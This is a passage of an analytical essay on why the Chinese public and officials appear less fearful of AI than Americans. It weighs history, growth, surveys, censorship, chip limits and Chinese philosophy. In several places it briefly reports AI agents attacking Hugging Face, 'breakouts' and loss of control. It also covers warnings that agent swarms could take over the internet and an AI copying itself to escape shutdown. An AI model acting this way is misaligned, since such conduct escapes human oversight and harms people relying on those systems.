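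In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School finds similar reasoning before the Communist Party existed. The reformer Kang Youwei, who watched foreign powers carve up the late Qing empire, concluded that Europe's strength came from its material power, not its philosophy. He wanted the state to send students abroad to learn about machinery, industry and naval power. Later shocks had a similar effect. The Gulf War of 1991 convinced Chinese military planners that they were decades behind the Americans, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 strengthened the push for technological independence. China's main AI strategy, the New Generation plan of 2017, uses the phrase "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". By contrast, the White House's AI Bill of Rights in 2022 and the European Union's AI Act started from possible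 harms to people's rights, according to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

Past humiliation is a constant, so it cannot by itself explain why Chinese attitudes and policies have changed. Zheng Wang (2008) uses historical memory to explain why popular movements turned from protest against corruption and dictatorship in the 1980s to anti-Western nationalism in the 1990s. But the Opium Wars happened long before both decades, so if memory helped cause the turn, the cause must lie in how people came to recall the past, which is a matter of politics. Carnegie Endowment researchers find that AI policy has also moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China's leaders judged their country's technology and economy. The lesson of humiliation might still matter, but mostly when leaders feel that China is behind.

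A country can reason this way without a century of humiliation. Trump drew the same conclusion from a history of American dominance when he rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Yi Wang also finds Chinese intellectuals and internet users who dispute the lesson. The lesson probably helps Chinese leaders justify a race that they would have had reasons to run anyway. It does much less to explain why ordinary people in China like chatbots.

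### Growth that people remember

Rising prosperity may better explain ordinary people's optimism. The Star's *Where are China’s AI doomers?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, retells the technology writer Afra Wang's story about her grandmother, whose children needed a clock to be punctual for school and who made a five-hour journey on foot to get one. Her grandmother now shops compulsively on a smartphone while delivery drones fly over her building. Someone with that experience could reasonably expect AI to be one more improvement.

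China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025. Most people went from paying in cash to paying by phone without ever using a credit card. New technology arrived together with better housing, better health care and higher incomes, so people had good reason to associate it with them. A forty-year-old American has also seen plenty of new technology, but a much smaller rise in living standards.

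The New York Times report also describes a simpler factor: AI in China is useful and often free. Driverless taxis run in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots save people a wait at the hospital, and assistants in map and shopping apps suggest where to eat or which shoes to buy. Chinese companies have even given away cash and luxury cars to attract users. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, says people are already feeling the benefits, while unemployment and inequality still seem remote.

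Usefulness and economic growth are rival explanations for hope about AI, though writers often combine them. If growth is the cause, people who remember poverty should be the most hopeful, and the quality of current AI shouldn't matter much. If usefulness is the cause, heavy users should be the most hopeful, including those too young to remember a poorer China. The Melbourne survey found that younger people trusted AI more across its 47 countries. This fits the usefulness explanation better, but the pattern may not hold within China, and young people everywhere tend to like new technology.

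### Hope in countries without China's history

A comparison with other countries is a stronger test. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), Kelley, Yang and colleagues from Google and Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. China was not among them, which makes the results more useful here because Chinese history can't explain them. The researchers asked people whether AI would be good or bad for society in the long term, and had them write down the feelings that the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. Coders sorted these written answers into groups, sometimes placing an answer in more than one.

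| Country | Expect AI to be mostly good for society | Describe AI as exciting | Describe AI as worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 51% | 36% | 9% |
| Brazil | 38% | 23% | 21% |
| Nigeria | 37% | 25% | 11% |
| South Korea | 23% | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 21% | 15% | 30% |
| Canada | 20% | 14% | 33% |
| Australia | 18% | 17% | 31% |
| France | 18% | 10% | 31% |

The three poorer countries are the most hopeful. Their histories have little in common with one another or with China's, and two had not been growing quickly. Brazil had recently been through a deep recession, and Nigeria's economy had shrunk in 2016. So neither a long boom nor Communist Party rule is necessary for optimism about AI. People with poor public services may have more to gain from AI. In Nigeria, 78% expected it to improve health care, compared with 56% across the whole sample.

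South Koreans were the least excited about AI of all the people surveyed, even though their country became rich faster than almost any other in history. This doesn't fit the idea that rapid growth makes people enthusiastic about AI. But they weren't very worried either. Six in ten said that AI could turn out well or badly depending on what happens, and they were the most likely to describe it as useful (19%). Kelley and colleagues connect this with how much of the technology South Koreans already use, from factory robots to phones that check what is in the fridge. Perhaps a memory of fast growth makes people less afraid of machines without making them enthusiastic, but one country isn't enough evidence to tell.

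The survey predates ChatGPT, and the researchers warn that its samples do not represent the general population, particularly in Brazil, India and Nigeria. The Indian respondents were 70% male, with an average age of 30, and people on Indian online panels have a reputation for giving agreeable answers. Still, the Melbourne survey, which included China, found much the same divide five years later. Acceptance of AI was 27 points higher in China than in advanced economies. Emerging economies in general were 19 points higher, which leaves eight points that could be specific to China. This division is rough, because emerging economies differ from rich ones in more than income, but it leaves less for China-specific explanations to account for than their proponents assume.

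### Catching the last bus

Asterisk makes a good case that mass layoffs are one source of China's enthusiasm for AI. In 1997 the Chinese state decided to keep its strategic enterprises and let the others restructure, merge or collapse. By the end of 1999 more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in the state sector. The north-east suffered most. In Tiexi, a district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. They lost more than wages, because their work unit, or *danwei*, had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and schools.

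Meanwhile the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. People saw some neighbours rise and others fall very quickly, and many decided that those who had lost out were lazy or unskilled. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes what followed as a "last bus" mentality, a fear that whoever misses the current opportunity will never get another. In the early 2000s the opportunity was English, and crowds filled stadiums to shout English phrases together. Later it was coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite repeated state warnings about its security.

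Officials seem to share the same fear. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that Chinese experts criticise provinces for rushing into AI whether or not it suits their economies. The Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region with no obvious advantage in AI, said the region "cannot be absent" from the field.

The story fits the behaviour well, but it is less clear that the layoffs caused it. If they did, the fear should be strongest in the north-east and among people old enough to remember them. Asterisk says that the mentality has since spread to all classes and regions, which may be true but makes the claim very hard to test. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026), a magazine article about young professionals in Hangzhou, describes ten people in their twenties learning to build software with AI on a living-room floor. Their teacher, KC, is barely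 past 20 and cannot remember the 1990s. These people face 18.9% unemployment in their generation, very high property prices in the big cities and rent that they can only just afford. Those pressures might be enough to explain why they are learning to use AI, even without the history of layoffs.

The film scholar Lyu Xinyu, whom Asterisk quotes, saw Tiexi as a replay of what had happened in the American Midwest and Germany's Ruhr. Yet Americans did not respond to the collapse of their factory towns by rushing to embrace the next disruptive technology, so lost jobs alone cannot explain China's eager adoption. Asterisk suggests that Americans who call for a pause believe people can still steer or stop the change, whereas Chinese workers in the 1990s had no such option. This is convincing, but it means that the political system explains at least as much of the difference as the layoffs do.

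If dread is part of Chinese optimism, as the essay argues, people could quickly turn against AI once the courses stopped leading to jobs. Optimism based on forty years of improvement should be harder to weaken.

### When the Chinese public says no

Nearly every account of Chinese optimism also mentions confidence in regulation. Some parents told the New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would never allow a model to produce anything harmful. Bequelin's broader explanation is that people assume the Party is answerable for what AI does because Xi says the Party leads everything. Bequelin contrasts this with the West, where companies and governments often talk as though nobody decides what effects AI has.

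Chinese people are not relaxed about genetically modified (GM) food, even though the state supports the technology. They should be if general trust in the state explains their mood about AI. China was among the first countries to grow GM crops commercially, and its president urged scientists to "boldly research and innovate" in the field. But *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* (Cui and Shoemaker, 2018), which surveyed 2,063 people from every province, found that 11.9% supported GM food, 41.4% opposed it, and the rest were neutral. Only 11.7% trusted the government on the subject, and 23.2% trusted scientists.

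Opinion was less hostile in 2002, when a survey in five provinces found 57% in favour and 11% against. The surveys used different questions and places, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but *From Mind to Mouth*, a study of how Chinese people talk about GM food, also reports that the share who considered it safe fell from 35% in 2002 to 13% in 2012. The study attributes this to a public quarrel between Cui Yongyuan, a famous television host who made a film about the dangers, and Fang Zhouzi, a science writer who defended the technology, but the quarrel only began in 2013, so it can't explain the earlier fall. Food scandals are a more likely explanation. *Factors Affecting Social Media Users’ Emotions Regarding Food Safety Issues* mentions contaminated milk powder and dyed duck eggs among the incidents that shook public confidence.

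The case counts against several of the historical explanations. Rising incomes did not make people trust the technology. Opposition was higher among households earning over a million yuan a year (51.6%) than among those earning under 80,000 (34.2%), and people born before 1969, who had seen the whole boom, were far more opposed (59.3%) than people born after 1990 (18.5%). National humiliation could also be turned against the technology. In Cui and Shoemaker's survey, 13.8% agreed with a claim that GM technology from the United States might be bioterrorism against China and that a patriot should therefore oppose it. Fear of foreign power can thus lead to rejection of a technology as well as to a race to develop it.

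Chinese people did not oppose all genetic modification. In the same survey, 46.8% were in favour of GM medicines such as insulin and 12.8% were against. People seem to have judged each use by how it would benefit them and what they had heard about it. GM insulin helps diabetics far more than GM soya beans help shoppers. Most uses of AI are probably closer to insulin in how much they benefit users, but AI has not yet had a scandal like the one over milk.

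Gene-edited babies provoked a faster reaction. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of two newborn girls to protect them from HIV. *The Public Perception of the #GeneEditedBabies Event Across Multiple Social Media Platforms* (Ni, Wan and colleagues, 2022) sampled 2,000 posts about it from each of four platforms, and bilingual students labelled whether each post supported or opposed what he had done. Among posts that took a position, 84.9% on China's Weibo were opposed, compared with 85.9% on Twitter, 61.2% on Reddit and 52.6% on YouTube. The difference between Weibo and Twitter is too small to be meaningful with samples of this size. The other differences are also weak evidence of public opinion, since the labellers agreed only moderately in the first round and people who post are not a cross-section of the public.

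The Chinese public generally favoured human genome editing before the scandal, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Afterwards, people still distinguished between its uses. A 2019 Sun Yat-sen University report, cited in *Making sense of it all*, found that over 60% supported gene editing as a treatment, while nearly 70% opposed it for purposes such as raising intelligence. People who make this distinction could presumably also distinguish between a hospital chatbot and an AI system that nobody can stop.

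But people who condemned He Jiankui on Weibo were agreeing with their government. *Comparison of public discussions of gene editing on social media* reports that Chinese investigators said he had pursued "personal fame and profit" and had evaded supervision. The affair shows that Chinese people can reject a technology on ethical grounds, but not that they would be free to do so if the state were promoting it.

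### Bomb shelters, social media and insecure work

The Cold War may help explain American fears of AI. For forty years Americans knew that nuclear weapons, which their own scientists had built, could end civilisation in an afternoon. People who grew up with that idea might find it easier to believe the same of AI. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist recalls hiding under a flimsy school desk during nuclear drills and thinking it would be a miracle if he lived to be ten.

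But the drills left him sceptical. He later heard that nuclear winter, and then climate change, would kill everyone, and he learned to separate real dangers from apocalyptic talk. His childhood has little to do with why he now takes AI more seriously; he does so because so many well-informed people are worried. If others reacted as he did, Cold War memories may have calmed as many Americans as they frightened. American adults also ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction, so any lessons they drew from nuclear war did not carry over very strongly to AI.

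China also feared nuclear attack during the Cold War. Anyone who attributes American fear of AI to that war has to explain why it left no such fear in China. Bequelin mentions that Beijing's first subway line was partly a civil-defence project against a Soviet attack. The army built the line and for a time reserved it for its own use. The memory of the Cold War may matter more among policymakers, for whom the years after 1945 offer a model of how governments might handle a technology that could kill everyone.

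Disappointment with social media is more recent. Technology companies promised to bring people together, but many Americans now associate them with surveillance, manipulation and unhappy teenagers. Some of the same companies sell AI. One American in the 2019 survey wrote that seeing advertisements for things they had only talked about made it seem that their phone was listening. Such suspicion is also common in countries that are more hopeful about AI. In every country surveyed except India, between 50% and 64% of respondents thought AI would leave them with less privacy, including in Brazil and Nigeria, where excitement was more common than worry. Resentment of technology companies can explain what Americans complain about, but it doesn't make a country pessimistic by itself.

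Insecure work has the same weakness as an explanation. Americans are most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, which makes sense if workers who have seen little benefit from earlier technology expect little from AI. Yet young Chinese people with poor prospects are signing up for AI classes, perhaps partly because they have no independent unions to turn to. Yaqiu Wang mentions a recent Chinese court ruling that a company could not fire a man on the grounds that AI had taken his job, but he had to win that protection from the state because he could not organise for it.

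### Chips and the distance to a takeoff

*China is scared of AI* (Kyle Chan, 2026) explains the difference without any history older than the American chip controls of 2022. American companies believe that recursive self-improvement could soon produce a takeoff, after which progress would be too fast for people to control. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but because their computing power is limited and their progress is slower, they think a takeoff is still a long way off. Chinese officials seem to agree. If neither group expects a crisis soon, they have little reason to slow down for one.

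Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that an AI apocalypse feels like a first-world problem, because they believe they trail the Americans by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab adds that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because they work with more advanced systems. If so, a Chinese engineer who moved to a laboratory in San Francisco would soon start to worry, regardless of what he had learned at school about the Opium Wars.

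This argument has a gap, because Chan also writes that the best Chinese models are nearly as powerful as the American ones. If the Americans are close to a takeoff and the Chinese are only months behind, a Chinese takeoff can't be very distant. The two claims are consistent only if computing power matters more for a takeoff than model quality. That is possible, since a company may be able to train one excellent model but lack the chips to run thousands of copies as researchers. Even so, a runaway American system would also affect China, so being far from a takeoff should reassure Chinese engineers only about their own systems.

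The explanation fits the timing, since Chinese officials have talked more about losing control of AI as models have improved and accidents have multiplied. Besides Xi's speech in July, Chan points to a senior cybersecurity official who cited the American breakouts and warned of "extreme loss of control". The regulators' 2026 update of their safety framework, published in September, describes AI as increasingly capable of deception. A fixed national memory would not produce this growing concern. Chan's argument doesn't apply to the general public, though, because few people who use AI apps know or care how many chips the developer owns.

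### What nobody can organise against

Media control and the ban on independent unions can explain much of why people in China say little publicly about the risks of AI. According to The Star, censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Company heads are careful too. Yaqiu Wang notes that when Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, is asked why he builds humanoid robots, he always answers that it makes money. Executives who saw Jack Ma of Alibaba disappear from public view after he criticised financial regulators may prefer not to discuss whether AI threatens humanity.

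The GM case helps to distinguish enthusiasm for a technology from a lack of public criticism. *How does Information Exposure Affect Public Attitudes Toward GMO in China?* reports that almost two-thirds of respondents in that survey thought media coverage and online rumours about GM food were mostly negative, and that officials at one point avoided the subject because it was so sensitive. Critics of a state-backed technology could therefore reach a huge audience, and the public turned against it. It is uncertain whether the critics caused this, since the scandals had already done damage. But the case suggests that Chinese opinion about AI could also change if hostile stories circulated as freely.

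Warnings about extinction, by contrast, do circulate in China. AI Frontiers reports that AI Era, an influential WeChat account, summarised Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI the day after he published it. If people in China can easily read the argument, censorship cannot be the main reason so few of them seem to fear extinction. The absence of campaign groups may matter more, because in the United States their lawsuits and lobbying produce more news about the danger.

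### Which explanations hold up

Income and everyday usefulness best explain the Chinese public's optimism, because they also explain optimism in Brazil, India and Nigeria. Memories of economic growth may add to it, though South Korea and GM food show that growth does not reliably make people enthusiastic about new technology. For companies and officials, the distance to a takeoff and the wish to catch up explain more than events before 1949, which mainly influence the language they use. Political control explains the lack of visible opposition. The Cold War is the weakest explanation, because both countries lived through it.

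These judgments rest on comparisons, not causal tests. Bequelin, Asterisk and the New York Times all offer interpretations, and the surveys record opinions but not their causes. A researcher could test the effect of the layoffs fairly directly. Some factories in the north-east closed in the late 1990s while similar ones nearby survived, so the researcher could ask the children of workers from both how they feel about AI today. If the children from the closed factories were more afraid of missing out, that would suggest the layoffs help explain the fear. If there were no difference, today's unemployment would be the likelier reason for the crowded AI classes.

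## Do philosophy, religion and fiction explain the difference?

Another common explanation is that the difference comes from older traditions in religion, philosophy and fiction. Christian Europe expected history to end in a last judgement, and its writers told stories about creatures that turn on their makers, so Americans supposedly find it easy to imagine superintelligence destroying humanity. Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers saw people, animals and things as parts of one constantly changing order, so Chinese people can supposedly accept an intelligent machine as another part of it.

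The current form of this explanation comes from Lily Kuo's New York Times report of September 2026, which The Straits Times republished. Hürriyet's Turkish retelling, *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?* ("How likely is an AI apocalypse?"), includes a Chinese blogger who compared Western fears of AI to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and said that Chinese culture has no such storytelling tradition. Liang Fang of Concordia AI told Kuo that in Chinese culture people are part of nature and everything else comes from nature too, including AI, so people see the technology as a companion and not as a threat to their existence. Liang heads AI safety and governance at Concordia, so this view of nature evidently doesn't stop a person from working on AI's risks.

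Other people in the same report explained the calm without appealing to philosophy. The writer Afra Wang pointed out that China's leaders can cut off a whole city's electricity at once, which makes it hard to persuade them that something in a computer is frightening. Jie Cai, who until recently studied AI safety at Tsinghua, said that most people around him ignore the risk of losing control of AI because they think the technology is still at a very early stage.

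### Why a cleverer machine might not matter

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing, has made the philosophical case most fully. From late 2017 she brought AI scientists and philosophers together for workshops, which led to a Chinese book with 17 contributors in 2020 (Berggruen Institute, *Intelligence and Wisdom*). A shorter English volume edited by Song, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, followed in 2021.

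Song's main argument in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* starts from the claim that none of the three traditions puts humans at the top of the universe. In their view, people have always lived with other beings that may be more capable than they are in some ways, such as the immortals of Daoist religion. A machine that surpassed humans would be another such being, so its arrival need not lead to disaster. Song suggests that this is probably why China has panicked less than the West.

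This addresses the fear of losing status but not the fear of dying. Only people who believe that humans are the crown of creation have that position to lose to a cleverer machine. But giving up the belief doesn't protect anyone from a machine competing for the same land or electricity. In Zeng Yi's comparison, people build a road over an ants' nest even though the ants presumably never thought they ruled the world.

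Song also thinks that Chinese culture accepts uncertainty unusually well, and traces this to the *I Ching*, or Book of Changes, which describes a world in constant change. She quotes its German translator, Richard Wilhelm: "There is no situation without a way out." But constant change does not guarantee that humanity could recover from every catastrophe, since the universe could go on changing without any people in it.

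A related argument concerns what makes someone human. Bertrand (2026) points out in *What's left for us after AI?* that Europeans named the species *Homo sapiens*, "wise man", so a machine that thinks better seems to threaten human identity. Confucians define a human being by *ren* (仁), which means both benevolence and humaneness, and a machine can be brilliant without having any. Song reports that Confucians nevertheless seem to be the most alarmed Chinese philosophers, because robots that care for the old could weaken the family ties on which Confucian ethics depends.

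Song qualifies her explanation. She says that human-centred thinking is prevalent in industrialising China, whatever classical thinkers taught. Many of the philosophers also doubt that machines will ever exceed human intelligence, which would keep people calm in any culture. And the idea of unity with nature can lead to the opposite conclusion from Liang's. Many Chinese philosophers consider AI unnatural and therefore want people to guide it, and sometimes suppress it, out of respect for natural ways of life. If the same doctrine can justify both welcoming and suppressing AI, we can't use it to predict which a Chinese person will favour.

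### What Zhao Tingyang would forbid

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote the most alarming chapter in Song's volume. He had already written about superintelligence as an existential risk, which is why the researcher Jeffrey Ding compared him to Nick Bostrom in the title of his newsletter.

1. Great ability doesn't make a machine dangerous. Every useful machine beats people at something, and people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness.
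2. A being with self-awareness and free will can choose any evil deed. This already makes humans the most dangerous intelligent creatures on Earth.
3. A self-aware AI would have the same freedom and much more power.
4. A machine is very unlikely to become self-aware just by getting better at its work, because no algorithm can change the rules that its makers gave it. Scientists would have to build the ability in.
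5. People should therefore stop developing any AI that could reflect on itself.

Zhao supports the fourth step with a comparison to mathematics. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel constructed an arithmetical statement that in effect means "this statement cannot be proved". Zhao thinks a mathematical system would never have examined itself in this way if Gödel had not forced it to. He also argues that a machine asked for the last digit of pi would calculate for ever, whereas a person would see that the task is absurd and put it aside.

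This step is weak. Programmers can easily write a program that gives up after a minute, or one that alters its own code. Zhao could reply that such a program still follows its programmers' rules, but human brains follow the rules of chemistry, and people can still reflect on themselves.

The first step matters more because the ban depends on it. Self-awareness isn't needed to explain what the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. If a goal and enough skill are sufficient for people to lose control of an AI, Zhao's ban would be too narrow, because it would permit a very powerful system that never thinks about itself.

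His earlier essay proposed broader precautions. According to Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, Zhao wanted abundant energy, so that people and a superintelligence would not have to compete for it, and a kind of bomb that would destroy any AI that tried to modify its own programming. Taken literally, the second precaution would prohibit the "complete self-training" that Zhipu is working towards. But it would not stop an AI from writing a better successor, since that would leave its own program unchanged.

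Zhao argues that people carry on regardless because modern societies put the individual first, and what is rational for each individual may not be rational for humanity. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, described his own work in almost these terms. He wrote that other companies' models would still end his career if he stopped, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", as ChinaTalk translates him. Zhao's remedy is *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", a system in which the whole world, not the nation, is the basic political unit. It would remove the incentive to race, but countries would have to cooperate on an enormous scale to set it up, and their failure to cooperate is the problem it is supposed to solve.

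More recently Zhao has attacked alignment, the effort to make AI share human values. In a talk at Tsinghua in June 2025, which nfultz (2026) quotes in translation on a social network, he said that aligning AI with human nature carries a risk of "human species suicide". He argued that people are selfish, greedy and cruel, so an AI that imitated them might learn to be dangerous. Most alignment researchers would answer that they want AI to act in ways people approve of, not copy how they behave. But today's models learn from human writing, so some copying is hard to avoid. Zhao's objection therefore applies better to how companies train AI than to what alignment researchers want.

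Zhao does think that Europe and China have different traditions. He traces AI and gene editing to the European idea, which grew out of medieval theology, that human beings can make themselves into whatever they want. But he doesn't conclude that China can relax, and one of his main illustrations is the biblical story of the creator and the creature. God could safely give people free will because he would always be infinitely stronger than they were, whereas people now want to give it to something stronger than themselves.

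### Symbiosis as a goal

Zeng Yi's chapter in the Chinese edition of Song's book is about building a harmonious, symbiotic society of humans and AI. The Chinese word for symbiosis, *gongsheng* (共生), literally means "living together". According to her lecture slides from the University of Tokyo, Song uses it for a wider philosophy of "co-becoming", in which beings develop through one another. In biology, symbiosis also includes parasitism, so two species can live together without both benefiting.

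Zeng thinks people still have to build a good symbiosis with AI, so his hope for a shared future gave him a reason to be careful about which machines they would share it with. In 2023, three years after the book appeared, he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He told Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023) of the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily that large models were developing fast enough to turn potential risks into real ones within weeks. He said companies were all rushing to build such models, but few people talked about how to prevent the harm. He thought six months would be too short to finish that work and that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

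Xia Yonghong (夏永红, 2025), a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, has developed a more detailed version of symbiosis. He argues that engineers can't capture human values precisely, because those values depend on common sense that nobody knows how to write down. An AI would need a body and experience of the world to form values from the bottom up, but those values might be hostile to humans and threaten their survival. Xia therefore wants designers to design AI so that humans and machines benefit from each other's survival and recognise each other's values.

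The principles are attractive, but the first would be hard to maintain with a superintelligence. People can offer electricity and repairs to a machine that needs them. If it learned to obtain both by itself, it would no longer benefit from human survival. Xia's solution would then depend on whether the machine still recognised human values, which is the same uncertain process that he worries about.

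### Philosophers who are not calm

Song's English volume includes conflicting views of what AI is or could become. Gai Fei, writing from a religious Daoist viewpoint, suggests that superintelligent machines could be a new class of immortals, "Digital Celestials", and might help people transcend their own limits. Liu Fenghe, drawing on Buddhism, denies that a machine could ever be conscious. Zhang Xianglong sees "the seeds of consciousness" in the deep-learning methods behind current AI. Li Chenyang thinks Confucians should care about AI, and would give it higher moral standing if it learned to make ethical decisions.

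Gan Chunsong, a Confucian who regards the existential risk from conscious AI as serious, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that Confucianism makes people calm about AI. He argues that conscious robots might decide for themselves what gives their existence meaning, and use their physical and mental superiority to protect their own interests. This is very close to the supposedly Western conflict between creature and creator. If machines do become conscious, he wants people to give them a capacity for family affection, a distinctively Confucian remedy for a danger that an American safety researcher would recognise.

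In *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age*, the liberal literary scholar Tao Dongfeng sees AI as both a route to a new technological totalitarianism and one of its tools. His objection is political, and an American civil libertarian could agree with it without knowing anything about Chinese cosmology.

The ancient sources are just as divided. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, an old gardener refuses a device that would spare him carrying water by hand, because people who use machines develop a "machine-heart" (机心), a mind that schemes and calculates. Bertrand contrasts this with Aristotle, who imagined looms that wove by themselves and wondered what they would mean for society. In this comparison, the Chinese gardener is more suspicious of machines than the Greek philosopher. An excerpt published by Big Think mentions the Mohists, an ancient Chinese school that sided with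 artisans and defended invention against the Confucian ideal of passing on what already exists. It also quotes a nineteenth-century German who called early photography blasphemous. China has had apocalyptic movements too. The Yellow Turbans, who were Daoist rebels, proclaimed in 184 CE that the old heaven was dead, and later Buddhist sects expected a future Buddha to renew a ruined world.

### Frankenstein and the dark forest

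Western fiction supplies many of the images in the American debate. Frankenstein's creature takes revenge on the man who made and abandoned him, and in the *Terminator* films a military AI starts a nuclear war when people try to switch it off. But China also has an old story about an unruly artificial man. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist text, a craftsman shows a king a lifelike mechanical performer, which winks at the royal concubines. The furious king is about to have the craftsman killed when the craftsman takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and glue.

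China's best-known science fiction writer is more pessimistic than Hollywood. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilisations hide from one another like hunters in a forest. None can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one may suddenly make a technological leap, so the safest policy is to destroy any other civilisation on sight. The same reasoning applies equally well to superintelligence. Millions of Chinese readers know this argument, yet most of them still seem to like AI.

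Fiction also crosses borders easily. When Liu Shengyu described the future he feared, he named *Cyberpunk 2077*, a Polish video game based on an American role-playing game. He expects to end up as a "mecha pilot" for AI agents, an image from Japanese robot cartoons. According to the introduction to Tao's essay, users of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu discuss AI turning against humans, and some describe this as a kind of salvation from a corrupt society. Older Chinese people may have encountered fewer stories about rebellious machines, but a Chinese engineer in his twenties has probably seen as many as an American engineer of the same age.

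### Old traditions and recent attitudes

The 2019 survey by Kelley and colleagues is evidence against the idea that expecting an apocalypse makes people afraid of AI. If it did, people in religious countries should be more worried than people in secular ones, but the survey found something close to the opposite. Nearly everyone in Nigeria is Christian or Muslim, and both religions teach that the world will end in judgement, yet Nigerians were far less likely to describe AI as worrying than people in France, one of the least religious countries in the survey. People in Indonesia, which is mostly Muslim, are also hopeful about AI. South Korea fits the cultural explanation better, because it has a long Confucian and Buddhist history and relatively few people there were worried.

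Long-standing traditions such as Confucianism and the Christian belief in an apocalypse cannot easily explain recent changes in attitudes, and the century of humiliation has the same problem. Since 2022, Chinese people have become more hopeful about AI, and their officials have begun to warn about losing control of it. Academic interests have changed just as quickly. In Song's volume, many philosophers doubted that artificial superintelligence (ASI) was possible. By June 2026, ethicists led by Yang Qingfeng at Fudan University in Shanghai were treating it as a subject for policy, as the title of Yang (2026), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, suggests.

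A large international study by Wang found that individual differences shape people's views of AI more than culture does, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025). Wang's study used Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which compare countries on traits such as individualism and tolerance of uncertainty. Brauner and colleagues also report that in Sindermann's comparison of China and Germany, people in both countries who were more neurotic, meaning more prone to worry, tended to fear AI more.

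These findings are easy to overstate. Individual traits can predict one person's attitude better than culture does and still not explain why two countries differ on average. Suppose people in two countries of equal size rate AI from 0 to 100, with national averages of 70 and 50 and a standard deviation of 20 points within each country. The variance within the countries is 20² = 400. Each national average is 10 points from the overall average of 60, so the variance between the countries is 10² = 100. Nationality then accounts for only 100 ÷ 500, or 20%, of the total variation, even though the averages differ by 20 points. Hofstede's dimensions are also a poor measure of specific religious beliefs, such as belief in Daoist immortals.

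Culture may still affect which comparisons come to mind, or make a Chinese newspaper more likely to choose the word "companion" than "monster". Researchers could test the influence of religion by comparing people in China who grew up in strongly Buddhist, Christian and non-religious families but have similar incomes, ages and education. If their upbringing made little difference to their fear of AI, it would be hard to argue that religion causes the much larger difference between China and the United States.

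### Arguments that don't depend on ancestry

The philosophers' arguments can be useful even if they explain very little about public opinion. *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou's review of Zhao's 2022 book, mentions a vague view that Chinese philosophy may struggle with the questions AI raises. Zhao's attack on alignment is a good answer to that view. To respond to it, anyone who wants AI to have "human values" has to specify which humans and which values they mean. An American engineer can accept or reject the argument without being a Confucian.

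The same is true of Western warnings. Even if someone first took AI risk seriously because of *The Terminator* or the Book of Revelation, engineers would still have to examine machines to find out whether one could copy itself to escape a shutdown.

Some of the Chinese ideas could become practical rules. In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, Wang Qian and Zhang Wei start from the old principle that the Way should govern technique (以道驭术), meaning that people should decide what a technology is for before they decide how far to take it. They propose assessing major decisions in advance and stopping at set stages to reconsider. A company could do this by deciding before a training run which test results would make it stop. They also count "putting people first" (以人为本) among China's traditional principles. This is in some tension with Song's emphasis on traditions that don't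 put humans at the centre, though the phrase usually means that policy should serve people.

Other ideas concern what would happen to people if AI worked well. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Bell (2026) writes that Confucians and Marxists both want to free people from material necessity, and asks what people would do after that. Zhao thinks humanity could resist AI's bad effects but might "die of all the good things AI creates". Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology at Renmin University in Beijing, worries more about humans becoming like machines than about machines becoming human, which is a modern form of the old gardener's objection. An office worker who lets an AI write every letter and make every decision may lose something even if AI never threatens human survival. Neither a shutdown switch nor a ban on self-aware machines would restore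 what was lost.

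## Why do American warnings about superintelligence meet distrust in China?

People ask who is making an argument and what he stands to gain, though neither determines whether it is sound. The American warning that Beijing answered most sharply in 2026 came from Dario Amodei, whose company sells AI and who wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Chinese officials, journalists and engineers responded within two days and said more about his plans for their country than about the danger he described.

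### A slowdown and a lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop, because AI had started to help build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved equally badly might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

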